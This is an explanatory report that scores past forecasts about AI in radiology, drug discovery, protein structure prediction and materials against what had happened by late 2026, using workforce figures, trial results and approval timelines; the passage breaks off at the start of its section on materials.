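The best-known forecast about AI in medicine came from Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. In late 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now", referring to the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. DOTmed quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, would do better than radiologists because it would get far more experience. The New Republic also quotes the hedge that followed, which many retellings omit: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The five-year date passed in late 2021 and the ten-year date in late 2026.

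### A prediction and a piece of advice

Hinton's remark combined a prediction about software reading scans with advice to stop training radiologists. Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the audience, thinks Hinton was right about the direction of progress but does not defend the advice. Hinton had the expertise to predict how well software would do this, but his advice also depended on hospitals, regulators, insurers and the rest of a radiologist's job, which he knew much less about.

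The advice was also the bolder claim, because training takes so long. After college, an American radiologist spends four years in medical school, one in general medicine, four in radiology and one or two in a subspecialty. Students who entered medical school in 2016 are only now reaching their first permanent posts. Turning them away made sense only if AI would by now be doing enough of the work, in enough hospitals, for the existing radiologists to manage the rest.

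In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and that he now expected radiologists and AI to interpret most images together. The narrower reading is fair to his prediction, since the reason he gave, that software would see more examples, applies only to looking at images, but it doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists.

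Other people have instead exaggerated the forecast. A comment in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* restates it as saying that by November 2026 deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely, apart from legal requirements. That is much stronger than Hinton's actual prediction, although it is close to what he assumed in his advice.

### The workforce ten years later

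The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist interviewed in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A recruiting platform counted 7,469 vacancies in May 2026, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa) gives a slightly lower figure of $520,000, up 48% since 2015. US consumer prices rose by about a third over that period, so the real gain was about a tenth.

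Stempniak reports in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists by 2025, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton's forecast prompted the clinic's radiologists to set up a team to assess AI tools, and the clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology and cardiology.

US training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, Mousa reports. If they had stopped recruiting when Hinton spoke, the country would now be missing about five classes of graduates, or more than 5,000 radiologists. The forecast may have contributed slightly to the shortage. The radiology resident who wrote in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

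By early 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Clearance allows a company to sell a device but doesn't show that doctors use it or benefit from it. Roughly half of US radiologists use AI in some way, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*. Mousa cites a 2025 survey in which only 19% of respondents who had begun to pilot or deploy AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

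### AI beside the radiologist: mammography

An early kind of AI became widely used in breast screening but didn't have the promised effect. The FDA approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying doctors extra for using it in 2001. By 2010, doctors used it for about 74% of US mammogram readings. Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, seven of which had adopted the software. Doctors at those seven did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

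Newer software has done much better, and the strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in Sweden, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first estimated the risk of cancer. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, aided by the system's marks on suspicious areas.

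| Result | AI with radiologists | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers (diagnosed between screenings) | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported screening would be followed by more interval cancers. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Gommers and colleagues had set 1.20 as the acceptable limit beforehand, and the whole interval fell below it, so the trial showed that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse. The 12% difference could easily be due to chance, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026)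 presents it as a reduction caused by AI.

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it also needs careful interpretation. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer afterwards. Because the women were assigned at random, both groups should have had about the same number of tumours, so many of the extra ones found at screening would probably have caused no symptoms within two years. Finding such tumours early may save lives or lead to unnecessary treatment, and two years of follow-up is too short to determine which.

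In an earlier analysis of the same trial, AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing health professionals. For most women, though, the results support using AI in place of the second reader. The reduction in workload would be much smaller in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

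### AI alone against doctors

Tests of AI on its own come closest to what Hinton predicted. In September 2026, researchers at a hospital in Hangzhou, Alibaba's DAMO Academy and other institutions published a paper in *Science* on RADAR, a model that looks for 146 conditions in abdominal CT scans. According to the paper's abstract, they trained it on more than 400,000 scans and doctors' reports on them, so nobody had to mark each tumour by hand.

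The researchers then gave scans from 300 patients to the model and to 26 radiologists from 14 institutions. On average, RADAR did better than all 15 junior radiologists and eight of the 11 senior ones, and the other three scored slightly higher, according to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026). Radiologists in a hospital would also have the patient's history and blood tests, which might help them do better than they did with scans alone.

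General-purpose models have improved quickly but still lag behind specialists. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* tested them on 50 difficult cases in September 2025. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly and the best model about 30%. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) that a new Google model scored 51%, ahead of the trainees' 45%.

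Their laboratory's next version, with 200 cases and 16 models, also measured confidence. A confident correct answer earned full points, a confident mistake lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. The most accurate model was nearly level with the radiologists on raw accuracy, but on the confidence-adjusted points the radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. This gap would matter to a hospital that wanted software to read scans alone, because the software would need to hand off the cases it was likely to get wrong.

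Results on ordinary chest X-rays were worse. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compared several systems with two radiologists on a balanced set of questions. Every system was less accurate than both radiologists, and trailed one of them by 13 to 36 percentage points. Some systems could answer questions without relying on the X-ray, which casts doubt on high scores in tests that don't check for this.

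Language models have done better against doctors when the evidence is written down. In April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston published experiments in which OpenAI's o1-preview matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis and planning care, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). One experiment used the records of 76 randomly chosen emergency patients. At triage, when staff know least about a patient, the model gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two physicians, according to Hoodline (2026). The gap shrank as more information came in.

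With 76 patients, each of those percentages has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the model's lead over the better physician is uncertain. The model also worked only from written records, according to Smithsonian Magazine, and could not examine patients. But the study tested o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, so the results probably understate what 2026 models can do.

A newer study also found mixed results. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) compared models with four emergency physicians in China on 307 real cases of chest pain. On one measure the physicians scored 33.6%, below four of the models. The physicians worked from translated cases adapted to Chinese practice, which may have lowered their score. But the models that failed tended to base the diagnosis on a single test result. In the heart attacks they missed, they typically looked at about one measurement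 of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, although three were available and the trend mattered.

The table scores Hinton's prediction at both of his dates, and his advice at the later one.

| Threshold | AI reads scans better, late 2021 | AI reads scans better, late 2026 | New radiologists not needed, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Partly met: ahead in tests on some single findings | Partly met: ahead of most radiologists on abdominal CT, behind on chest X-rays | Missed: no system can do the whole job |
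| Product | Partly met: tools for single findings on sale | Partly met: about 1,050 cleared devices, most of which need a doctor | Missed |
| Adoption | Missed | Missed: about half of US radiologists use AI, mostly as an aid | Missed: more radiologists, and thousands of open posts |

A stricter grader could mark the whole prediction wrong, because Hinton said "better than radiologists" without limiting the claim to certain scans. But his prediction about AI's capability was much closer to correct than the state of the profession suggests.

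### Watson, Khosla and other forecasts

IBM made a more specific promise than Hinton did. In March 2012, a year after IBM's Watson computer won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the company and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York announced that they would train Watson to advise cancer doctors. They aimed to start a pilot with a few oncologists in late 2012 and to distribute the system more widely in late 2013. Hospitals in Thailand and India were among the first to adopt it, in 2014 and 2015, so IBM did distribute the system more widely, but later than it had forecast.

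The forecast failed at the adoption threshold. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a separate Watson project and never used it to treat patients. In 2018 the news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents in which specialists had criticised "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. Part of the difficulty was that Watson learned largely from the treatment choices of doctors at Sloan Kettering, so its recommendations tended to reflect one wealthy hospital's preferences. IBM sold much of its health data business in 2022.

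The investor Vinod Khosla said in June 2019 that any radiologist who planned to be practising in ten years "will be killing patients every day" (Dworetzky, 2019). The deadline is 2029, so the forecast is still open. It will come true only if AI reads scans so well that involving a radiologist makes the results worse. In the RADAR study, radiologists' sensitivity rose by about 10% when they used AI, but testing Khosla's claim requires comparing AI alone with AI plus a radiologist. His more famous claim, that machines would replace 80% of doctors, usually appears without a deadline, so it can't be scored.

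The physicians Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel made three forecasts in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in September 2016, shortly before Hinton spoke. One was that algorithms for predicting how patients will fare would come into use within five years. By 2021, hundreds of US hospitals were using such a program to warn of sepsis, so that forecast came true on time. But an outside test that year found that the program missed two thirds of sepsis cases, which casts doubt on its promised benefit.

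They also expected machine learning to displace much of the work of radiologists and pathologists within "years, not decades". This has not happened yet, but the phrase sets no clear deadline. Emanuel went further in 2017, saying that radiologists would soon be out of work, according to Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input* (2025). Their third forecast, that algorithms would improve diagnosis more slowly, over about a decade, has been reasonably accurate about what algorithms can do. Hospital records don't yet show whether diagnosis in general has improved.

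Sceptics have made mistakes too. In 2025 Gans wrote that AI was "far, far away" from a device that could diagnose whatever was in an image without being told what to look for. He was discussing an essay by Mousa, who wrote that each question needed its own model. RADAR, which appeared about a year later, checks for 146 conditions at once. It covers only one part of the body and one kind of scan, so it only partly contradicts Gans's view, and his prediction can't be formally judged because he gave no date.

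Hinton may have become too pessimistic. In 2023 he predicted that deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, according to The New Republic, but RADAR matched them on abdominal CT three years later.

### Why radiologists are still in demand

Most tools that hospitals can buy are narrower than the recent research models. A typical product detects a single finding in one kind of scan, such as nodules in a chest CT. Mousa reports that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of the scans that Americans have. Accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points when a tool moves to a hospital with different equipment and patients. Of the models in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a tool that mistook surgical staples for bleeding.

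Liability and payment rules give hospitals reasons to keep radiologists even where the software is accurate. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of US malpractice payouts, and insurers fear that one faulty program could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Many policies therefore cover only readings that a doctor has reviewed. IDx-DR, a program that screens photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is allowed to work without a doctor, but its maker had to agree to cover damages from its mistakes. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Medicare and Medicaid also pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading. In 2026 the head of New York's public hospitals said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", but a hospital that did so would lose those payments.

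Reading scans is also only part of the job. In a 2012 study that Mousa cites, staff radiologists at three hospitals spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, teaching and discussing results with other doctors. In the RADAR study, AI help shortened the average reading by 30.7%. The same reduction applied to 36% of the working day would save about 11% of a radiologist's time. A reader of Mousa's essay objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans, and for them the saving would be close to 31%.

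Growing demand can cancel out savings of that size. If the other duties grow along with the number of scans, an 11% saving disappears once doctors order about 12% more scans. Radiology caseloads in the United States rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. An ageing population and wider insurance coverage explain some of this, but faster reading can also increase demand. When a hospital in Vancouver replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 27% more productive at reading plain X-rays and 98% more productive at CT within a year, and it laid none of them off. Across the United States, where hospitals were making the same change, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Doctors who no longer had to wait days for a report ordered scans they would once have done without.

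## Promises about drug discovery, checked against the clinic

Regulators often rely on tests on stored images when they clear scan-reading software for sale, but a company must test a new drug in people before selling it, which usually takes most of a decade. This timetable is well known, so when someone has promised results from AI drug discovery by a certain date, we can often tell how likely that was at the time.

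### From target to approval

Drug developers usually start with a target, such as a protein that contributes to a disease. They look for a molecule that changes what the target does, improve it, and test it on cells and animals. Getting from a target to the first human trial often takes three to six years, according to the review *AI in Drug Discovery*.

The table shows what happens once developers have chosen a molecule. The durations from phase 1 onwards come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* and are averages for drugs approved between 2011 and 2020, including the gaps between trials. The year for animal tests is a rough estimate. The shares are FDA figures taken from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

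| Stage | Question | Duration | Share that move on | Years since choice of molecule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal safety tests | Is it safe enough to try in people? | About 1 year | – | 1.0 |
| Phase 1 (20 to 100 people) | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 2.3 years | About 70% | 3.3 |
| Phase 2 (up to several hundred patients) | Does it seem to work? | 3.6 years | About 33% | 6.9 |
| Phase 3 (300 to 3,000 patients) | Does it beat the alternative? | 3.3 years | 25 to 30% | 10.2 |
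| Regulator's review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 1.3 years | – | 11.5 |

A successful molecule chosen in year 0 therefore typically wins approval in year 11 or 12. Some drugs get accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. These drugs finish clinical development about three years sooner, so approval comes in about year 8. A few drugs have been faster still. Pfizer first made the main ingredient of Paxlovid, its Covid-19 pill, in July 2020, and the FDA fully approved the drug in May 2023. But Pfizer built on its earlier work against a related virus, and in a pandemic it could find patients quickly and see within weeks whether they recovered.

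Only about 6% of the drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3, based on multiplying the shares in the table (0.70 × 0.33 × 0.275). Other estimates are higher. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* reports that 7.9% of drugs entering phase 1 win approval. In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) traced more than 21,000 compounds through trial records and estimated that nearly 14% do.

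The same numbers show how much AI could help at each stage. If it cut the search for a molecule from four and a half years to 18 months, the whole path would shrink from about 15 years to 12. If it raised the phase 1 success rate from 70% to 87%, the share of drugs that get through all three phases would rise only from about 6% to 8%. Doubling the phase 2 success rate would double that share. Andreas Bender and Isidro Cortés-Ciriano, who both study computational drug discovery, similarly argued in 2021 that better decisions about which drugs to take into trials would help far more than faster chemistry. They gave no dates, so their argument can't be marked right or wrong, but the trial results so far fit it well.

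### Promises with dates

In January 2023 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2025 more than 30% of new drugs and materials would be "systematically discovered using generative AI techniques", up from zero. Generative AI programs produce new text, images or, in this case, molecules. Wiles (2023) published the forecast on Gartner's website, quoting Brian Burke, a research vice president at the firm.

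If "new drugs" means newly approved drugs, this prediction was close to impossible from the start. Even a quickly developed drug approved at the end of 2025 would usually have existed as a molecule by about 2017, yet Gartner put the share at zero in 2023. That left less than three years for discovery, trials and review, and Gartner says on the same page that discovery alone takes three to six years. The health data company IQVIA (2026) counts 79 new active substances that reached patients worldwide in the latest year, so 30% would have been about 24 drugs. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026).

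Gartner's forecast of 30% by 2025 was wrong on the first reading, and it was almost certainly wrong even if it counted drugs still in trials. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate that 67 of 6,147 drugs in clinical development, about 1%, were AI-discovered. That estimate is a few years old and includes drugs that entered trials long before generative AI existed, so the share among newer drugs must be higher, but it is very unlikely to have reached 30% by 2025. Gartner could also have meant molecules that companies found in their laboratories in 2025, in which case nobody can check the forecast, because companies keep most of those molecules secret.

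iTnews' *Fast tracking drug discovery in Australia with GenAI* also reports a more sensible Gartner prediction, that at least one drug candidate discovered with generative AI would reach phase 3 by 2025. Phase 3 typically begins about seven years after researchers choose a molecule, so the candidate had to exist by about 2019, when a few companies were already using generative AI to design molecules.

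Whether Gartner's forecast came true on time depends on whether optimising a molecule counts as discovering it. If it does, the relevant drug is GB-0895, an asthma antibody that its maker, Generate Biomedicines, says it "optimized using AI". Its first phase 3 trial started on 3 December 2025, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026*, which would put it four weeks ahead of Gartner's deadline. But the first patient reportedly received a dose only in January 2026, so if a trial begins with the first dose, the forecast was met a few weeks late. If optimising doesn't count, the first clear case is rentosertib, a lung drug from the Hong Kong company Insilico Medicine, whose first phase 3 patient received a dose in September 2026, about nine months late.

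Demis Hassabis runs both Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that Google's parent Alphabet founded in 2021. In January 2025 he said at Davos that Isomorphic would "hopefully" have AI-designed drugs in human trials by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *DeepMind’s Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year* (2025). That July the company's president, Colin Murdoch, said it was preparing for human trials. In January 2026, again at Davos, Hassabis moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026).

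The second date will probably also pass without a trial. On 17 November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $5 billion and that its laboratory results were "setting the stage for clinical entry". It had no drug in trials then. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) points out that the company did not name its first candidate or say when it would begin dosing people.

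Both of Hassabis's dates were reasonable, since a company founded in 2021 that took the usual three to six years would start its first trial between 2024 and 2027. But he also said that Isomorphic was working to shorten drug discovery from a decade or more to "weeks or months". After five years, Isomorphic is no faster than an ordinary drug company at reaching its first trial, though it may have spent much of that time building software that will speed up later projects.

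In January 2020, the British company Exscientia and a Japanese partner announced that DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, would be the first AI-designed drug to enter trials. Exscientia's chief executive, Andrew Hopkins, told BBC News that by the end of the decade AI could potentially create all new drugs. The words "could potentially" make this prediction hard to prove wrong. If he meant approved drugs, it is already very unlikely to come true, because most drugs approved in 2030 will have been in trials by 2026, and few of those came from AI.

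Recursion, a Utah company that photographs diseased cells and uses AI to identify compounds that make them look healthy, set a goal in 2016 of finding treatments for 100 genetic diseases by 2025. By 2025, it had no approved drugs.

| Promise | Deadline | Verdict, December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion (2016): treatments for 100 genetic diseases | 2025 | Missed | Recursion's stated goal |
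| Hopkins (2020): AI could create all new drugs | End of the decade | Still open | BBC News |
| Gartner (2023): over 30% of new drugs | 2025 | Missed for approved drugs | Wiles |
| Gartner: one generative AI candidate in phase 3 | 2025 | Met or met late, depending on the definition | iTnews |
| Hassabis (2025): AI-designed drugs in trials | End of 2025 | Missed | Bloomberg Law |
| Hassabis (2026): Isomorphic's first trials | End of 2026 | Still open | Reuters |

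Predictions about money have come true much faster than predictions about drugs. The annual State of AI Report forecast that a leading AI drug company would go public or sell for more than $1 billion. Recursion was worth about $2.9 billion when it listed in April 2021, and Exscientia reached a similar value that October, according to the report's *The Calls We Got Right*. Investors could buy the shares years before anyone knew whether the drugs worked. In 2024 Recursion bought Exscientia for about $700 million.

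### What counts as an AI drug

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is the drug most likely to be called the first approved AI drug. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it and sold it to the drugmaker Takeda. In two phase 3 trials, 69 to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% of those taking a placebo. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

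Nimbus relied on physics-based simulation, which uses the forces between atoms to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein. Chemists have used such methods for decades, and they don't have to learn from examples as modern AI does. Nimbus combined the simulations with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, does not call zasocitinib the "first AI-approved drug", because the company identified the compound in 2020.

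Computers helped Nimbus find the molecule zasocitinib, but AI did not choose its target, the protein TYK2. A rival pill, Sotyktu, blocks the same protein and has been on sale since 2022. Zasocitinib did better in a trial that compared the two drugs directly, with 35% of patients having completely clear skin after 16 weeks, against 14% on Sotyktu.

A looser definition could put the first approval of an AI drug in 2022. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the British company BenevolentAI searched its database of medical knowledge for existing drugs that might help, and picked baricitinib, an arthritis pill. The FDA approved it for patients in hospital with Covid-19 in May 2022. A stricter definition might require AI to choose both the target and the molecule, as Insilico says it did for rentosertib.

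The next table applies these definitions to two versions of the common forecast that regulators would approve the first AI drug by a certain year.

| What AI must have done | First drug to qualify | US approval | "By the end of 2025" | "By the end of 2027" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found a new use for an existing drug | Baricitinib for Covid-19 | May 2022 | Met | Met |
| Helped choose the molecule | Zasocitinib | Decision due in March 2027 | Missed | Likely to be met |
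| Chosen the target and the molecule | Rentosertib, if its trial succeeds | No date | Missed | Very likely to be missed |

The choice of definition can therefore move the date by most of a decade. It will also affect expert panels' forecasts of AI-discovered drug sales. Some analysts think zasocitinib could eventually sell $5 billion a year, so this one drug could determine whether such a forecast is correct.

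### Results in patients

Rentosertib is the best test case so far for a drug that AI largely invented. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico's software picked the protein TNIK as a target and generated molecules to block it. This took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, and the drug entered phase 1 in 2021.

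The phase 2a trial (a small, early phase 2 trial) gave 71 patients at 21 sites in China one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 mL more air than at the start, while patients on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 mL less. That is promising in a disease where patients normally only get worse. But each group had just 17 or 18 people, and the confidence intervals reported in *Nature Medicine* imply a margin of error of about 130 mL on the 119 mL difference, so the result could still be due to chance.

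The phase 3 trial, which should settle the matter, will treat about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for a year. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of the trial, between September 2029 and September 2030. The earlier date looks impossible, because the main results are not due until October 2029, according to the trial registry. With a review of average length, approval would come in early 2031, about ten years after the drug entered phase 1. Insilico seems to have saved about three years at the beginning, but its trials are taking roughly as long as other companies' trials.

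*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) examined whether AI-derived drugs do better in general by searching the pipelines of more than 100 companies that had built their research around AI. It found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. Of the 24 with phase 1 results, 21 had succeeded. Only ten had phase 2 results, and four of those had succeeded.

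| Phase | Successes | Success rate | 95% confidence interval | Historical rate used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68 to 97% | 40 to 65% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12 to 74% | About 40% |

How impressive the phase 1 result is depends heavily on the success rate it is compared with. The FDA says about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1. If that is the right baseline, 24 ordinary drugs would do at least this well about 4% of the time by chance. We can learn very little from the phase 2 result, because the true rate could be far below the industry's or nearly double it.

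The sample also favoured compounds with a lower risk of safety problems. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* notes that Jayatunga and colleagues defined "AI-discovered" broadly enough to include existing drugs for which AI found a new use. Many such drugs have already passed safety tests in people, which makes success in phase 1 much easier. Bender and colleagues make a related objection, summarised in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and familiar kinds of chemistry, where safety problems are rarer.

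IQVIA has since compared AI-enabled programmes with others at small drug companies. In the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in phase 1, which IQVIA sees as a real advantage over similar companies. The advantage is smaller than the 2024 study suggested. IQVIA also found that development times across the drug industry had risen to match the longest of the past decade, so any time that AI saves does not yet show in the industry-wide figures.

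*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives a plausible explanation for the pattern of better results in phase 1 and ordinary ones in phase 2, if that pattern is real. Phase 1 mainly tests whether the molecule behaves well in the body, and AI has become good at designing molecules that do. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and success there depends on how well researchers understand the disease.

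Several of the best-known failures fit this explanation. BenevolentAI's eczema drug was safe in its 2023 trial but did not relieve patients' symptoms, and the company cut its staff. Recursion dropped REC-994, a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain, after it showed little benefit. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug never got beyond an early trial, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). DSP-1181, the drug behind Exscientia's 2020 announcement, was acceptably safe in phase 1, but the partners dropped it.

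Other failures do concern safety. In August 2025 the software company Schrödinger halted SGR-2921, a leukaemia drug, after it contributed to two patients' deaths (IntuitionLabs). Schrödinger's physics simulations also helped Nimbus find zasocitinib, so if zasocitinib counts as a success for AI, SGR-2921 should count as a failure.

These failures count against the claim that AI has made drugs much more likely to succeed in trials. They don't show that AI makes worse drugs, since about two thirds of all drugs fail in phase 2.

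### Promises to end disease

The largest promises about AI and medicine have deadlines in the 2030s or later. Isomorphic says it aims to "solve all diseases" (Nolan, 2025, *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to ‘solve all diseases’ with AI*). In April 2025 Hassabis told the television programme *60 Minutes* that the end of disease might be within reach in the next decade or so. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that "powerful AI" could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years of its arrival.

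| Promise | Deadline | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan (2016): science can cure, prevent or manage all diseases | 2100 | An agreed list of diseases and a definition of "manage" |
| Amodei (2024): most cancer eliminated, with cases and deaths down by 95% or more | 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" | Cancer registries, and agreement on when powerful AI arrived |
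| Hassabis (2025): the end of disease | About 2035 | Death rates could prove it wrong, but no statistic could easily prove it right |

Amodei's claim about cancer is the easiest to check, because governments already count cases and deaths. His deadline is less clear, since people may never agree on when the period it covers began. Hassabis gives a rough date, but he qualifies it with "maybe" and "or so", which makes it hard to tell when he would be wrong.

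Current timetables make curing most diseases by 2035 extremely unlikely. Even a fast path from molecule to approval takes eight years, so nearly all of the drugs would have to exist by 2027. At 79 new substances a year, the world would gain about 800 in a decade, many of them for diseases that already have treatments. Doctors recognise thousands of diseases, and most of the rare ones have no approved treatment.

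Amodei replies that trials would become shorter. He argues that they are slow partly because most drugs work only slightly better than the alternative, so it takes many patients and years to detect the difference. A drug with a very large effect needs a smaller and shorter trial, and companies and regulators can move quickly when they have one, as they did with Paxlovid. His argument depends on AI producing drugs that work much better in patients, and phase 2 results don't show that yet. A large effect also shortens trials less for diseases that develop slowly. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia, for example, has to run until some participants would have developed dementia without the drug.

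### The protein structure problem

Protein structure prediction, an older problem in the same field, had the opposite history. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists had tried since the 1970s to calculate the shape from the amino acid sequence. Finding it in the laboratory could take months or years.

Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested methods of predicting protein structures, using structures the contestants haven't seen. Each prediction is scored from 0 to 100, and the organisers regard about 90 as comparable to a laboratory result. On the hardest proteins, the best team's typical score stayed around 40 from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's program AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on the hardest proteins and had a median score of 92 across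 all the contest's proteins.

The structural biologist Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate, said at the time that the advance had come decades before many people in the field would have predicted. His remark is good evidence that experts were surprised, but it can't replace dated forecasts, because he made it after the result was known and people often misremember what they used to expect. The CASP scores are firmer evidence, since anyone who had extended the trend from 2006 to 2016 would have expected no solution for a very long time.

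AlphaFold 2 also passed the later thresholds quickly. In 2021 DeepMind released the program and a free database of structures, which covered about 200 million proteins a year later. Biologists around the world now use it routinely. They did not need a regulator's permission, and they could check predictions against laboratory structures without waiting to see whether patients improved. The problem is solved only in a qualified sense, because AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's finished shape but not how it folds or moves.

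Hassabis founded Isomorphic because of this success, but designing a drug is a harder problem. The company has to predict where a small molecule will sit on a protein and how tightly it will bind. In February 2026 it reported that on the most unfamiliar test cases its new system placed the molecule accurately about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2. The company could get a perfect score on that test and still not know whether blocking the protein makes a patient better.

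## Promises about new materials, checked against the laboratory

New alloys and battery materials have no equivalent of the public trial registries that show how far a new drug has progressed, so their discoverers largely decide when to announce a discovery. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystals, and a laboratory in Berkeley, California, said its robots had made 41 new compounds. Chemists disputed both claims within months.

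### From a predicted crystal to a product

Most AI claims in this field concern inorganic crystals, which are solids such as table salt whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern. Researchers first calculate whether a proposed crystal would be stable. They use density functional theory (DFT), an approximation to the quantum mechanics of electrons, to work out its energy, and compare this with the energy of other substances that the same atoms could form:

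Decomposition energy = energy of the crystal − lowest energy of any mixture of competing substances with the same atoms

If the result is negative, the crystal should not break down into its competitors at absolute zero, the temperature these calculations assume. Suppose a crystal has an energy of −2.00 units per atom and the best competing mixture has −1.95. The difference is −0.05, so the crystal counts as stable. If someone then finds a competitor that lowers the mixture's energy to −2.03, the difference becomes +0.03 and the crystal drops off the list, although the crystal itself has not changed.

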